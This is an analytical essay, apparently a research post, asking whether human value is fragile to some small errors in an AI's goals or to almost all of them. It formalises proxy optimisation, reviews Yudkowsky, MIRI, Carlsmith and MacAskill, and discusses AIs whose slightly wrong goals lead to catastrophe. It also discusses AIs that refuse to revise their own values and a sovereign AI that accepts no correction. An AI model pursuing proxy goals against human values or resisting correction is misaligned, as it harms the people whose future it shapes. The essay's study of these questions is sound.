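# Is Value Fragile to Some Small Errors or to Almost All of Them?

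## The claim that value is fragile, and two ways to read it

"Value is fragile" is a thesis in AI safety. Its usual short form is that if a powerful AI has slightly wrong goals and reshapes the world, the result will be worth almost nothing by human standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, named the thesis in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. Since then, it has been a core argument for regarding AI as dangerous.

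The short form of the claim is ambiguous. "Slightly wrong" could mean wrong in certain ways, in which case a developer who avoided those errors would be fine. It could also mean wrong in almost any way. An argument for one reading can easily be mistaken for an argument for the other.

### Value functions, proxies and optimisation

A value function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The true value function, $f$, scores outcomes by human values. It is an idealisation that nobody has written down, but the thesis requires some such standard for measuring losses. The AI has its own value function, $g$, which came from its training or programming. Any difference between $g$ and $f$ is a departure. If the departure is small by some stated measure, $g$ is a near-miss goal. Researchers also call $g$ a proxy for $f$, especially when somebody chose or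 trained it as a stand-in.

The AI then acts on the world, making outcomes that score well on $g$ more likely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) represents the AI's optimising power by a single number $k$. At $k=0$ the AI changes nothing. As $k$ grows, probability concentrates on the outcomes that score highest on $g$. One simple rule with this behaviour multiplies the starting probability of each outcome $x$ by $e^{k g(x)}$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

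Their example is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. If both trains go straight on, the outcome scores 0.9 on the human scale. If only the second train turns, it scores 0.7, and if only the first turns, 0.4. If both turn they crash, which scores 0. Now suppose the AI's value function agrees with the human one on the first three outcomes and gives the crash a score of 1. Starting from equal chances for all four outcomes, the rule above gives these results:

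| Optimising power $k$ | Expected human value, AI has the true value function | Expected human value, AI has the near-miss goal | Chance of a crash with the near-miss goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 70% |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 99% |

A weak optimiser with the wrong goal does about as well as no optimiser. A strong one reliably finds the top of its own ranking, and the single wrong score happens to sit there. (One wrong score in four may not seem small. But each extra switch doubles the number of configurations, and with twenty switches one wrong score is less than a millionth of the total.)

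### Three readings

Let $N$ be the set of near-miss goals. Call a goal $g$ ruinous, written $R(g)$, if strong optimisation for it leaves human value at or below some very low level.

On the existential reading, at least one small departure loses almost all value:

$$\exists\, g \in N : R(g)$$

"Existential" is the logician's word for "there exists" and has nothing to do with existential risk.

On the almost-all reading, small departures lose almost all value except for a share with probability near zero. If $D$ is a probability distribution over $N$, and $\varepsilon$ is a number close to 0, then

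$$P_{g \sim D}[R(g)] \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

There is also a middle position, the sizeable-fraction reading, on which the probability of ruin is too large to ignore but well short of 1:

$$\delta \leq P_{g \sim D}[R(g)] < 1 - \varepsilon$$

Where to put $\delta$ is a matter of judgement. When the stakes are the whole future, one in a hundred might be plenty.

The almost-all reading entails the existential one as long as some small departures exist, and the sizeable-fraction reading entails it too. The existential reading entails neither of them, because one small departure can be ruinous while a great many others do little harm. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, by the research group Dovetail, points out that putting a minus sign in front of a description of human values is about as small an edit as one can make, and that an AI optimising for the result would bring about the worst outcome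 available. This is a ruinous small departure, at least if we measure smallness by the length of the edit. But it also notes that small changes usually have small effects. Suppose value depends on one dial $x$, with $f(x) = 1-(x-a)^2$, so the best setting is $a$. An AI that mistakes the best setting for $a + 0.1$ will set the dial there, however powerful it is, and lose only 0.01 of the value, and all other small errors about the best setting are mild too.

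Dovetail holds the middle position. It expects that a "non-trivial fraction" of the approximate values an AI would actually end up with would be catastrophic under plausible optimisation, and that another non-trivial fraction would turn out well.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. That error alone is no reason to expect the system to disempower humanity. If the example is right, it refutes the claim that every small error is ruinous, but not the claim that almost every one is, because even a thousand exceptions may together have almost no probability.

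Both the existential and the almost-all reading are true of telephone numbers. A ten-digit number has 90 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one digit, because each of the ten digits can be wrong in nine ways. Nearly all of these neighbours reach a stranger or nobody. Even if one happened to reach a cousin, the other 89 would still be failures. The comparison comes from *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, a 2013 summary of the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

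A cake recipe is different. Using salt in place of sugar ruins the cake, but a few more grams of flour, a slightly larger egg or another two minutes in the oven will hardly matter. The existential reading is therefore true of recipes, since some small changes are ruinous, but the almost-all reading is usually false. Someone who uses telephone numbers to explain the fragility of value has already assumed the almost-all reading, because the dispute is over whether human values are more like a telephone number or a recipe.

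### Why "almost all" needs a distribution

The telephone case is unusual in having a finite list of errors, 90 in all, and it seems natural to count each once. The recipe has no such list, because the flour can be off by any amount, and the share of errors that ruin the cake depends on the cook. A cook who works from unlabelled jars will ruin many cakes, but almost none will be ruined if the jars are labelled and the scales are only slightly off.

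Suppose that, in the railway example, exactly one of the AI's four scores is wrong, the AI has unlimited optimising power, and only the crash counts as ruin. The wrong score could be anything between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many near-miss goals, and the share of them that is ruinous is undefined until we choose how to weight them.

If the error is equally likely to fall on any of the four outcomes, and the wrong score is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the AI causes a crash 2.5% of the time. In 75% of cases it still picks the outcome people like best, so nothing is lost. If the error always falls on the crash, perhaps because the trainers never let trains collide and so never checked how the AI scores a collision, the AI causes a crash 10% of the time. If the error also always raises the crash's score above 0.95, the AI causes a crash every time. The almost-all reading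 has gone from false to true because the distribution over departures changed, while the junction, the human values and the rule for what counts as small stayed the same.

A simplicity prior, the obvious candidate for a neutral distribution over goals, doesn't determine the probability of ruin on its own. It gives more probability to goals that a shorter computer program can specify, but program length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine that runs the programs. Cross shows why this matters in a follow-up post, *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*. For any ruinous near-miss goal, one can build a universal machine that reserves its shortest programs for printing that goal and uses longer ones for everything else. Under that machine's simplicity prior, the probability of ruin can be made as close to 1 as one likes, and the same construction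 with a harmless goal can bring it as close to 0. A preference for simplicity therefore yields a number only if somebody can also say which machine resembles the training process.

We also can't predict how a near miss would turn out by counting possible goals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how likely very good futures are, observes that hardly any of the ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are everywhere because engineers were aiming at flight. Similarly, even if most conceivable near misses were ruinous, that would show little about a near miss that developers had worked hard to get right, though it would show more if their methods left the remaining errors to fall at random. To make a prediction, we would need to know how likely real developers and real training are to produce each kind of goal.

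### What a complete claim has to fix

Someone who asserts that value is fragile has to settle five things before anyone can check the assertion:

1. The quantifier: whether at least one small departure is ruinous, or a sizeable fraction, or almost all.
2. The closeness measure, meaning the rule that decides which departures count as small. The railway example counts wrong scores. A cap on the size of the error at every single outcome is much stricter, and Cross grants in *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* that it does screen out the worst goals.
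3. The distribution over departures. The existential reading can do without one.
4. The optimising power. At the junction, the same near-miss goal is nearly harmless at $k=1$ and disastrous at $k=50$.
5. How much loss counts as catastrophic, and measured from where.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) treat the value of the future as a product of many factors and ask how much of the best achievable future people are likely to get. In this model, a single bad factor can remove most of the value. If nine factors are at 1 and the tenth is at 0.05, the future has lost 95% of its possible value. That future might still be far better than the present, and most people would hesitate to call it a catastrophe.

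Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose measuring outcomes from baseline value, the value that the world would have if nobody deployed the AI, rather than from the best possible future. An outcome below the baseline is harmful, but the harm may be as minor as a robot knocking over a vase. They therefore add a second reference point, orthogonal value, which is roughly the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what humans want. An outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards orthogonal value. By this standard, an AI that delivers half of the best possible future may be a great success. The choice between the two standards can decide whether a given near miss counts as an example for a thesis about futures with "almost nothing of worth".

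Two recent results fill in these details very differently. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, assuming unlimited optimising power and setting an explicit ceiling on the human value that remains. They give no distribution, and they say that their theorems do not show that training is likely to produce such a proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, makes a near-universal claim that, under its conditions, virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable AI to catastrophe. The paper can support "virtually any" because it specifies a probability model, a level of capability and a threshold for catastrophe. Its claim covers every objective that carries too little information about human preferences, whether or not the objective is a near miss, so it isn't quite a claim about small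 departures.

The two readings imply different responses for a developer who has confirmed that its AI's goal is close to the right one but not exact. If only the existential reading is true, disaster remains possible, with a probability that could be one in two or one in a trillion, and the sensible response is to find out which departures are ruinous and test for those. If the almost-all reading is true of the process that produced the goal, the developer should expect disaster. Getting closer would then help very little unless the goal became exactly right, and it would be better to limit the AI's optimising power or build an AI that accepts correction.

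The two readings also need different evidence. One convincing example of a ruinous near miss is enough to establish the existential reading. Hand-picked examples can't establish the almost-all reading, however many there are, because people who look for ruinous cases will find them whether such cases are common or rare.

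## Which quantifier the original statements use

*Value is Fragile* contains three general claims: one about all futures, one about some errors, and one about most possible minds. Only the claim about some errors concerns near-miss goals.

### The 2009 essays

Yudkowsky starts with all futures. Unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes the future, he writes, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use when they revise their morals.) This makes inheritance a necessary condition. For every future $F$,

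$$F \text{ is worthwhile} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the goals that shaped } F \text{ inherited human morals in detail}$$

A paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, fails this condition. It is less clear that an AI that learned human values with a few mistakes also fails, since it has inherited a great deal. "Detailed" and "reliable" must allow for some errors, because later in the same essay Yudkowsky writes "Not every single blow will shatter all value". If the future is still worthwhile after such a blow, then by his opening claim the damaged goals still count as having inherited human morals in detail. If only a perfect copy counted, every imperfect copy would be ruinous, which is stronger even than the almost-all reading. Yudkowsky doesn't specify how much error the condition allows.

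He also softens the claim a few paragraphs later, saying that if the chain of inheritance breaks, the future turns out dull "with very high probability". That means nearly all futures rather than all of them. Both versions describe what happens after the chain breaks.

Only the sentences about blows concern near misses. Yudkowsky writes that human value has more than one dimension whose loss would by itself make the future worthless. He offers three candidates: boredom, caring whether one's feelings correspond to anything real, and valuing subjective experience, though he says he isn't quite sure the third case is possible. This is the existential reading, except that it requires at least two such dimensions instead of one.

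In all three cases, a whole dimension is missing. The essay has no example of a mind that has every dimension but gives one slightly too little weight. Yudkowsky's closing warnings also leave room for harmless errors. He worries about values "disturbed in the wrong dimension", and about someone who touches them "too hard in the wrong dimension". If some dimensions are the wrong ones to disturb, others presumably matter less, and "too hard" suggests that a small disturbance may be survivable even in a dimension that matters more.

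Yudkowsky makes the claim about most possible minds when he answers the suggestion that any intelligent agent would get bored. He replies that "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" would explore only as much as was useful, and then repeat the best option they had found. (An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest average score on its goal.) His claim is about all possible goals, both near to ours and far from them. The phrase draws on a picture in his earlier essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, where human minds are a tiny dot inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which lies inside a larger region of posthuman minds, which lies inside a sphere of all possible minds. A statement about most of the sphere can be true regardless of what the minds right next to the dot are like.

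We can't tell from the badness of most possible goals alone whether most goals that are nearly right are also bad. Suppose a telephone exchange connects your call even if you get one digit wrong. Of the ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, 91 would reach your friend: the correct one and the 90 that differ from it by one digit. Every number with a single wrong digit would work, but someone who dialled at random would have only about one chance in 110 million of getting through.

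In a comment thread on the essay, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one early reader pointed out that "vast majority" needs a measure, a rule for weighting the possibilities. He thought the measure should suit evolution, so that if two equally probable mutations compete and one dies out, the winner gets far more weight. Another reader complained that the essay's central claim was "not even properly defined". He suggested that defining it would require specifying an enumeration of utility functions and asking whether a random sample from it would be dull. He allowed that the claim might well be true if the enumeration listed the shortest functions first. This is the simplicity prior again, which depends on the choice of programming language.

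In his comments in the thread, Yudkowsky compares his task to explaining why a randomly chosen lottery ticket won't win: "big space, small target, poor aim". The comparison works for goals in general, but it can't settle what happens to near misses, because a near miss results from fairly good aim.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, also from 2009, has a shorter list. He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as things of which one could say that if you lose just one, "you lose most of the expected value of the Future". The claim covers all three, but for human values as a whole it again amounts to "some". This is also a weaker claim than the one in *Value is Fragile*. If losing sympathy had a 60% chance of making the future worthless and a 40% chance of doing no harm, most of the expected value would be lost, but a good future would still be quite likely.

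In the same essay, Yudkowsky is less worried about some other departures. If an alien species had independently evolved just those few qualities, he writes, "we might even want to be friends". He considers boredom critical, but allows that it can vary too. Aliens who count a slightly different shade of pixel as a new experience would have a civilisation that humans found almost entirely repetitive. Aliens who bored much more easily than humans would have a civilisation that seemed needlessly chaotic, and so lower in quality. But if their boredom is "similar enough" to ours, the two civilisations might be worth visiting. He thus describes one change to boredom that is close to ruinous, one that lowers a civilisation's quality and one that is fine, but he doesn't say what proportion of changes fall into each group.

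### The 2011 paper and the 2013 summary

Yudkowsky's conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) returns to the idea of inheritance. "Friendly AI" was his name for the project of making a superintelligent AI with good effects. The abstract describes the problem as solvable, though not simply, and recommends "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as the basis for further refinement. The title of the longer version, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, contains a quantifier.

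"Required" in the title also states a necessary condition, that every valuable future needs a complex value system behind it. This is a reason to reject proposals to give an AI one simple goal, such as maximising happiness, but not a reason to reject near misses. A value system with a hundred parts is complex, and so is the same system with one part missing or slightly wrong. Either could meet the title's requirement, which leaves open whether the resulting future would be good or terrible.

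MIRI's 2013 summary is more helpful because it lists complexity and fragility as separate theses. The complexity thesis describes a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function", which would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy because it is very unlikely to have the right preferences by chance. This is an almost-all claim about goals in general. It also loosely specifies a distribution, although "randomly generated" could describe many procedures.

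The statements about fragility cover near misses, and their quantifier changes from one sentence to the next. The first claim is that getting a goal system 90% right doesn't give you 90% of the value. Taken alone, this means only that value isn't proportional to accuracy. It would be true if a goal system that was 90% right gave you 70% of the value, or 99%. The telephone number comparison in the same sentence suggests something much worse. But the next sentence refers only to "multiple dimensions" of value whose elimination would remove almost everything, and "multiple", like "more than one", is existential.

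The example that follows is a species that shares almost all human values but has a "much lower" setting for boredom. This could count as a small departure because only one setting changes, or as a large one because that setting changes a lot.

MIRI ends the paragraph by comparing Friendly AI to a "satisficing threshold", meaning a level that counts as good enough, and contrasts this with gaining value in steps of 10%. The threshold is hard to reconcile with the telephone number, because imperfect goals beyond a threshold are all acceptable, whereas only the correct telephone number is good enough. (MIRI even allows that small differences in the makers' intentions may not matter much for an AI that works out human values indirectly by studying people.) Almost all near misses fall short of the threshold if it is very close to perfection, but most clear it if it is further off, and MIRI doesn't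 say where it is.

People remember the telephone number example, and it is the only part of the paragraph that supports the almost-all reading. But the boredom example, which is the evidence about human values, supports only the "some" reading.

### The thousand-byte specification

Yudkowsky goes further in a remark that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism*, a 2024 essay on how far the case for distrusting AI values extends to other people's values. Yudkowsky imagines someone starting to mutate an exact, 1000-byte specification of "worthwhile happiness". As the mutations build up, the value that an AI with the altered definition would create "falls off rapidly".

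This statement comes closer than any other in this literature to naming a distribution over departures. It has a definite starting point (the exact specification) and a process that produces errors (mutation). Carlsmith takes it as a sign that Yudkowsky at times seems to extend his point beyond the few omissions in *Value is Fragile* to "many directions of subtle permutation". That reading seems right, but the remark leaves a lot unsettled.

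The speed of the decline doesn't determine how many small errors are ruinous. Suppose, as a toy model, that each random edit has probability $p$ of destroying all value and otherwise does no harm, independently of the other edits. After $n$ edits the expected share of value that remains is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 5%, then 95% of the value remains on average after one edit, 60% after ten and 8% after fifty. Fifty edits change at most a twentieth of the specification. If $p$ is 90%, only a tenth of the value remains on average after the first edit. Most people would say that value falls off rapidly in both cases, although 95% of single edits are harmless in the first and only 10% are in the second. Yudkowsky would need the steeper curve to support the almost-all reading for the smallest errors.

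"Mutate" also needs a definition. There are 255,000 ways to replace one byte of a 1000-byte file with a different one, and more ways to delete a byte, insert one or repeat a passage. The effects of these edits depend on the language of the specification. If it is ordinary English, many edits are typos that wouldn't mislead a competent reader. If it is a tightly compressed file, one changed byte can garble everything after it. The minus sign in *Formalizing the fragility of values* was another tiny edit with an enormous effect. Some edits would produce gibberish, and an AI with a meaningless goal might do nothing, which is a different failure from skillfully pursuing the wrong goal.

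The remark about randomly mutating a 1000-byte file of human values applies to real AI only if developers and training introduce errors distributed somewhat like random edits. Katja Grace, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith cites, doubts that trained systems make the kind of error in Yudkowsky's examples. Her doubt also applies to random edits, although these are at least not chosen for their bad effects.

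Finally, the specification covers only worthwhile happiness, which is one part of what people value. Even if the value of an AI that pursues happiness alone falls rapidly, the value of one with many goals might not, because some goals might make up for an error in another. Having many goals could also make things worse, since there would be more places for a fatal error.

### How "some" turns into "almost all"

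Later writers usually state the thesis in a single sentence, and its meaning depends heavily on the verb. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value*, a reference page for AI safety researchers, defines fragility as the thesis that losing even a small part of the rules behind human values "could lead to" unacceptable results. With "could", the thesis is true if just one such loss leads to a bad result. But the definition then uses "just like" to compare this to dialing a telephone number, where one wrong digit will almost certainly not reach the right person. It therefore presents a possibility and a near-certainty as the same idea.

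The older LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* separates random goals from botched attempts a little more clearly. It says a "random AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) is "highly unlikely" to maximise human values, but says only that a poorly constructed one "might" turn people into blobs of permanent pleasure.

Other summaries merge the claim that value is fragile with a claim about most possible minds. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did this in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), where he set out the argument in order to reject it. (The Singularity Institute was MIRI's earlier name.) In his version, the dangerous AI has a design drawn from "the vast majority of mind-architectures", those that don't harmonise well enough with "the complex, fragile human value system". His sentence doesn't address an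 AI whose goals are nearly right.

The post *On the fragility of values* is ambiguous in a different way. It states in summary that "anything lost in the definition might doom us all", then defends the view that values are fairly robust once coded into a utility function. "Anything" sounds universal but "might" sounds existential, so the sentence could mean that every omission is ruinous, or that one can't tell in advance which omissions are. The stronger meaning fits the post's toy model, in which a utility function has a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and its value is the lowest of the hundred. If any one component is left out, an optimiser has no reason to keep it above zero. This reasoning depends on the model making every component indispensable, and it doesn't cover an error that keeps all hundred but misjudges one slightly.

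Carlsmith presents the general thesis as a lesson that is "easy to take away" from Yudkowsky's work, namely that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong utility function "tends to" lead to valueless or horrible places. He notes that the examples in *Value is Fragile* are all quite specific ways of being slightly wrong. The thesis also applies symmetrically to any two agents with slightly different values. If one optimises the future very hard, the other should expect, by default, to find little of worth in it.

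"Tends to" and "by default" don't specify a proportion. Linguists call sentences like "Mosquitoes carry malaria" generics. We accept that one even though most mosquitoes don't carry malaria, because the ones that do are dangerous. "Ravens are black" has the same grammar, but we use it to mean that nearly all ravens are black. "Slightly wrong values lead to disaster" could likewise mean that some slightly wrong values do, or that nearly all of them do.

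"Tends to" is somewhat stronger, since it suggests a regular pattern, but it still covers a wide range of frequencies. People who drive drunk tend to have accidents, though most drunken journeys end safely. "By default" describes what happens without intervention. Milk goes sour by default because it does so if nobody refrigerates it. To know what happens to an AI's values by default, one has to know which precautions count as part of the normal process and which count as interventions. The phrase therefore refers to the distribution of departures that the process would produce without intervention, but doesn't specify what that distribution is.

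Readers can easily slide from "some" to "almost all" with sentences like these. They see three vivid cases in which one missing value ruins everything, then a generic sentence that sums them up, and they remember that sentence as a claim about small errors in general. One commenter on the original essay had already made this slide when he agreed with Yudkowsky that an imprecisely chosen value function, relentlessly optimised, is "likely to yield a dull universe". Yudkowsky had written that some single errors would do this and had expressly denied that all would, but he hadn't said that an imprecise choice was likely to include one of them. Another commenter read him more closely, and wrote that on Yudkowsky's view the survival of many values wouldn't help if a single critical one were lost. On whether humans have any critical values, this commenter wrote "Maybe, maybe not".

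Critics can also confuse the two claims. Some take the thesis to be that basically any distance between an AI's values and the true ones loses everything. One harmless error is enough to refute that, but not the weaker single-blow claim. A defender can then reply with the weaker claim and go on using the stronger one, without either side noticing the change.

The telephone number and the thousand-byte remark both suggest that Yudkowsky believes something stronger than the existential reading. So does a passage, also quoted by Carlsmith, about building a sovereign AI, one that people would trust to optimise the future without accepting correction. Yudkowsky describes it as wanting "exactly what we extrapolated-want", meaning what people would want after much more knowledge and reflection, and as "therefore safe". But he presents exactness only as sufficient for safety, which leaves open whether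 something less exact would also be safe.

Carlsmith looks for an argument that would justify the general lesson, and the closest he finds is "extremal Goodhart". Two utility functions may agree well over familiar outcomes. An extreme optimiser searches a far larger space, where the agreement may break down, and then the outcome that scores highest on the wrong function is no better on the true function than a random outcome. If this happened for nearly every slight error, the almost-all reading would follow. Carlsmith grants that the argument is not airtight and that someone would have to explain when and why the agreement fails. Until someone does, "tends to" expresses an expectation of unspecified strength.

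### The statements side by side

| Statement | What it is about | Quantifier | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Value is Fragile*: no worth without "detailed reliable inheritance" | Futures in general | All, later "very high probability" | None given |
| *Value is Fragile*: "more than one" single blow shatters value | Near misses | Some (at least two) | None needed |
| *Value is Fragile*: "vast majority" of possible maximisers | Goals in general | Almost all | Missing |
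| *In Praise of Boredom*: lose one of three qualities, lose most expected value | Near misses | Some (three) | None needed to pick the three |
| *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (title) | Valuable futures | All | None needed |
| MIRI: a "randomly generated utility function" achieves nothing worthwhile | Goals in general | Almost all | Named, but with no procedure |
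| MIRI: nine digits out of ten | Near misses | Suggests almost all | Clear for telephone numbers, missing for values |
| MIRI: "multiple dimensions" are critical | Near misses | Some | None needed |
| Yudkowsky, quoted by Carlsmith: value "falls off rapidly" under mutation | Near misses | None stated, only a rate of decline | Random edits, with the language and type of edit missing |
| Alignment Forum: a small loss "could lead to" unacceptable results | Near misses | Some | None needed |
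| Carlsmith: slightly wrong goals "tend to" lead to valueless places | Near misses | Generic, no proportion | Missing |

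## Imagined futures with one value missing

Yudkowsky uses three thought experiments to support his claim that losing a single human value can make the future worthless. In each one, he describes the future a mind would build if it had almost all human values but lacked one.

In the boredom case of *Value is Fragile*, a mind finds a single highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. In another case, the mind knows which feelings people most enjoy, but not that the feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky says such a mind has become its own experience machine, a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a device that gives its users any experience they like while they float in a tank. In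 the consciousness case, an AI makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them, because the AI doesn't value subjective experience and nothing in its future is conscious.

Each case proves the existential reading if four things are true of it:

- A mind with this one value missing is possible.
- The omission counts as a small departure.
- A powerful optimiser with the remaining values really would produce the future described.
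- That future is worth almost nothing.

One successful case is enough to show that value is fragile to some small errors, so the other two aren't needed. More cases of the same kind wouldn't show that it is fragile to almost all of them. If human values had a thousand parts and somebody found thirty whose loss would be ruinous, we would know that at least 3% of single omissions are ruinous. We would still know nothing about the other 970, or about errors that aren't omissions.

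The value judgment in the consciousness case is the least disputed, since few people see any worth in a universe that nobody experiences. The case's weak point, as Yudkowsky concedes, is that unconscious minds of this kind may not be possible. Even if they are, an AI indifferent to consciousness would eliminate it only if unconscious minds did the same work slightly better or with slightly fewer resources.

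That gap is easy to close for boredom. Suppose the best possible experience scores 100, the next best scores 99.9, and the AI's goal places no value on variety. A maximiser will then fill every available moment with the best experience. By the AI's own measure, this is only a tenth of a percent better than repeating the runner-up, but it eliminates every other experience there could have been.

### Leaving a value out and getting it slightly wrong

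Katja Grace objects that all three minds lack something entirely, so they aren't evidence of what would happen if an AI had a slightly distorted idea of novelty or friendship. She also expects machine learning to omit fewer things outright than a person writing a list would, much as a system that learns faces from photographs is unlikely to leave out nostrils.

This objection doesn't defeat the existential reading if dropping one value from a long list counts as a small departure. It is a bigger problem for the almost-all reading, because if real errors are mostly distortions, three omissions are not a representative sample of them.

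A defender can point out that some distortions are also ruinous. For example, Yudkowsky's aliens who treat each new shade of pixel as a novelty have a sense of boredom, but they draw the line between "same" and "different" in a slightly different place.

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a theory on which near-duplicates of a good experience add less and less value. While drafting it, he considered a simpler theory on which only exact copies add nothing. As he explains in his responses to comments on the paper, a copy with one background object in another shade would then count in full, so the best future would be a vast number of lives that differ only in trivial details. Although the simpler theory was an attempt to specify the value of variety, it would have led a strong optimiser to something close to the boredom case.

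A third example is the wrong discount rate, which Moorhouse and MacAskill include in a list of single flaws that could make a future lose much of its value. Suppose the true value function counts every year equally, but an AI gives each year 2% less weight than the year before. The AI still cares about everything people care about, but the first 150 years have about 95% of the total weight, because $0.98^{150} \approx 0.05$. If it divided a fixed stock of resources in proportion to these weights, it would use up about 95% of the stock in those 150 years. If civilisation could have lasted a million years, about 5% of the stock would be left for the remaining 999,850 years.

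So errors other than omitting a value can also ruin the future. But these examples are hand-picked too, and a slightly different choice in each would have been harmless. A discount rate of one part in a billion per year would barely affect a million-year future.

MacAskill also answers Grace more directly. He argues that, if his theory is roughly right, even a future of joyful and highly diverse lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because all those lives might be human-like and leave out alien or artificial forms of life. This makes the best futures a very narrow target, but MacAskill is measuring the loss from the best possible future. Most people would be delighted with a galaxy full of happy and varied human lives, which is very different from Yudkowsky's future "whose loss you wouldn't mourn".

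### Would an AI come to dislike repetition anyway?

Some readers doubt that an AI could do without boredom. An agent that never tries anything new will miss better ways of reaching its goals, so perhaps any capable AI would come to dislike repetition because doing so helps it achieve its other ends. If so, the mind imagined in the boredom case couldn't exist for long.

Yudkowsky replied that most possible maximisers would explore only while exploring served their goals. He adds in *In Praise of Boredom* that people want a small, steady supply of novelty for its own sake. An agent that explores only as a means will do most of its exploring early, when it has a long time left to use what it discovers.

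A small model shows how lopsided this can get. An agent has $N$ choices to make. Each new option has a value drawn at random between 0 and 1, which the agent learns by trying it, and it can repeat any option as often as it likes. If it plans to try $n$ options and then repeat the best one, its expected total is

$$\frac{n}{2} + (N-n)\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The first term uses the average value of an untested option, which is a half. In the second, $n/(n+1)$ is the average value of the best of $n$ options. The total is highest when $n$ is about $\sqrt{2(N+1)}-1$, so the share of choices used to try new options shrinks as the future gets longer. An agent with 100 choices should use 13 of them (13%) to try new options. With a million choices it should use about 1,400 (0.14%), and with a trillion, only about one in 700,000.

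In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might use up one galaxy over a million years testing every plausible recipe, without making the same cheesecake twice. When further improvements become negligible, it turns the other galaxies into copies of the best one. It knows that a human would find this dull but doesn't care.

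This reply seems right about agents whose options keep the same value once learned, a condition Yudkowsky and Soares state for their cheesecakes. An agent with rivals, or in a changing world, would have reason to go on exploring. But it would look for useful novelty, and there is no reason to expect this to include new music or new kinds of friendship.

They also argue that an AI without boredom wouldn't choose to acquire it. An AI that wants only titanium cubes can predict that if it rewrote itself to seek happiness, it would be glad afterwards but there would be fewer cubes, so it declines. This comparison is less exact for a mind whose goals are nearly right. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom has almost all human morals and metamorals, and people's metamorals include some willingness to ask whether their values have a gap. A mind that inherited this willingness, which a cube maximiser lacks,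 might notice what was missing. The thought experiment therefore works only if the mind either can't question its values in this way or finds no fault when it does.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard pure calculation as the most likely outcome, but they write that language models might end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They conclude that an AI that began without "some seed of care" for a human value wouldn't grow to care about it. This answers the objection that the AI in the boredom case would later develop the missing value, but it doesn't show how often an AI trained on human values would lack the seed.

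### People who would welcome these futures

The fourth requirement was that the future described be worth almost nothing, and some people deny that it is. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason why a civilisation that had met its other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere, should not collapse into "orgasmium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Another commenter pointed out that some people can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times and still have fun. MacAskill reports that some of his readers regard endless copies of one excellent life as the best possible future.

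These people have a serious argument, which Forethought sets out with two imagined worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good and very different lives. In Homogeneity, the same number of people exist, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off member would be an improvement by the Pareto principle, under which a world is better if some people are better off and nobody is worse off. The improved world would have the same number of people at the same level of welfare as Homogeneity. By the principle of Anonymity, worlds that match in this way are equally good, so Homogeneity is better than the original Variety.

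MacAskill says that both principles hold in almost all prominent theories of population ethics. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky about boredom has to reject at least one of the principles.

MacAskill is willing to accept this drawback. He asks you to imagine living for an extraordinarily long time and choosing between a wide range of wonderful experiences and reliving the single best moment over and over, without ever getting bored. He thinks most people would choose the range, which suggests that they value variety for its own sake and not only as a cure for boredom. If variety matters within a life, he argues, it should matter to some extent across lives too. He acknowledges that his theory probably won't do much to persuade people who don't share the starting intuition.

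Someone can prefer Variety without thinking that Homogeneity is almost worthless. A billion copies of a blissful life might be worth half as much as a billion different ones. To conclude that Homogeneity is almost worthless, we need a theory of how quickly additional copies lose value. MacAskill's theory caps the value that each region of the space of possible experiences can contribute, and each experience contributes only to its own small neighbourhood. If a neighbourhood makes up a millionth of the space, endless copies of one experience can never have more than a millionth of the value of a fully explored space. But he holds that the second copy is worth almost as much as the first, so a homogeneous future could still be far better than an empty one.

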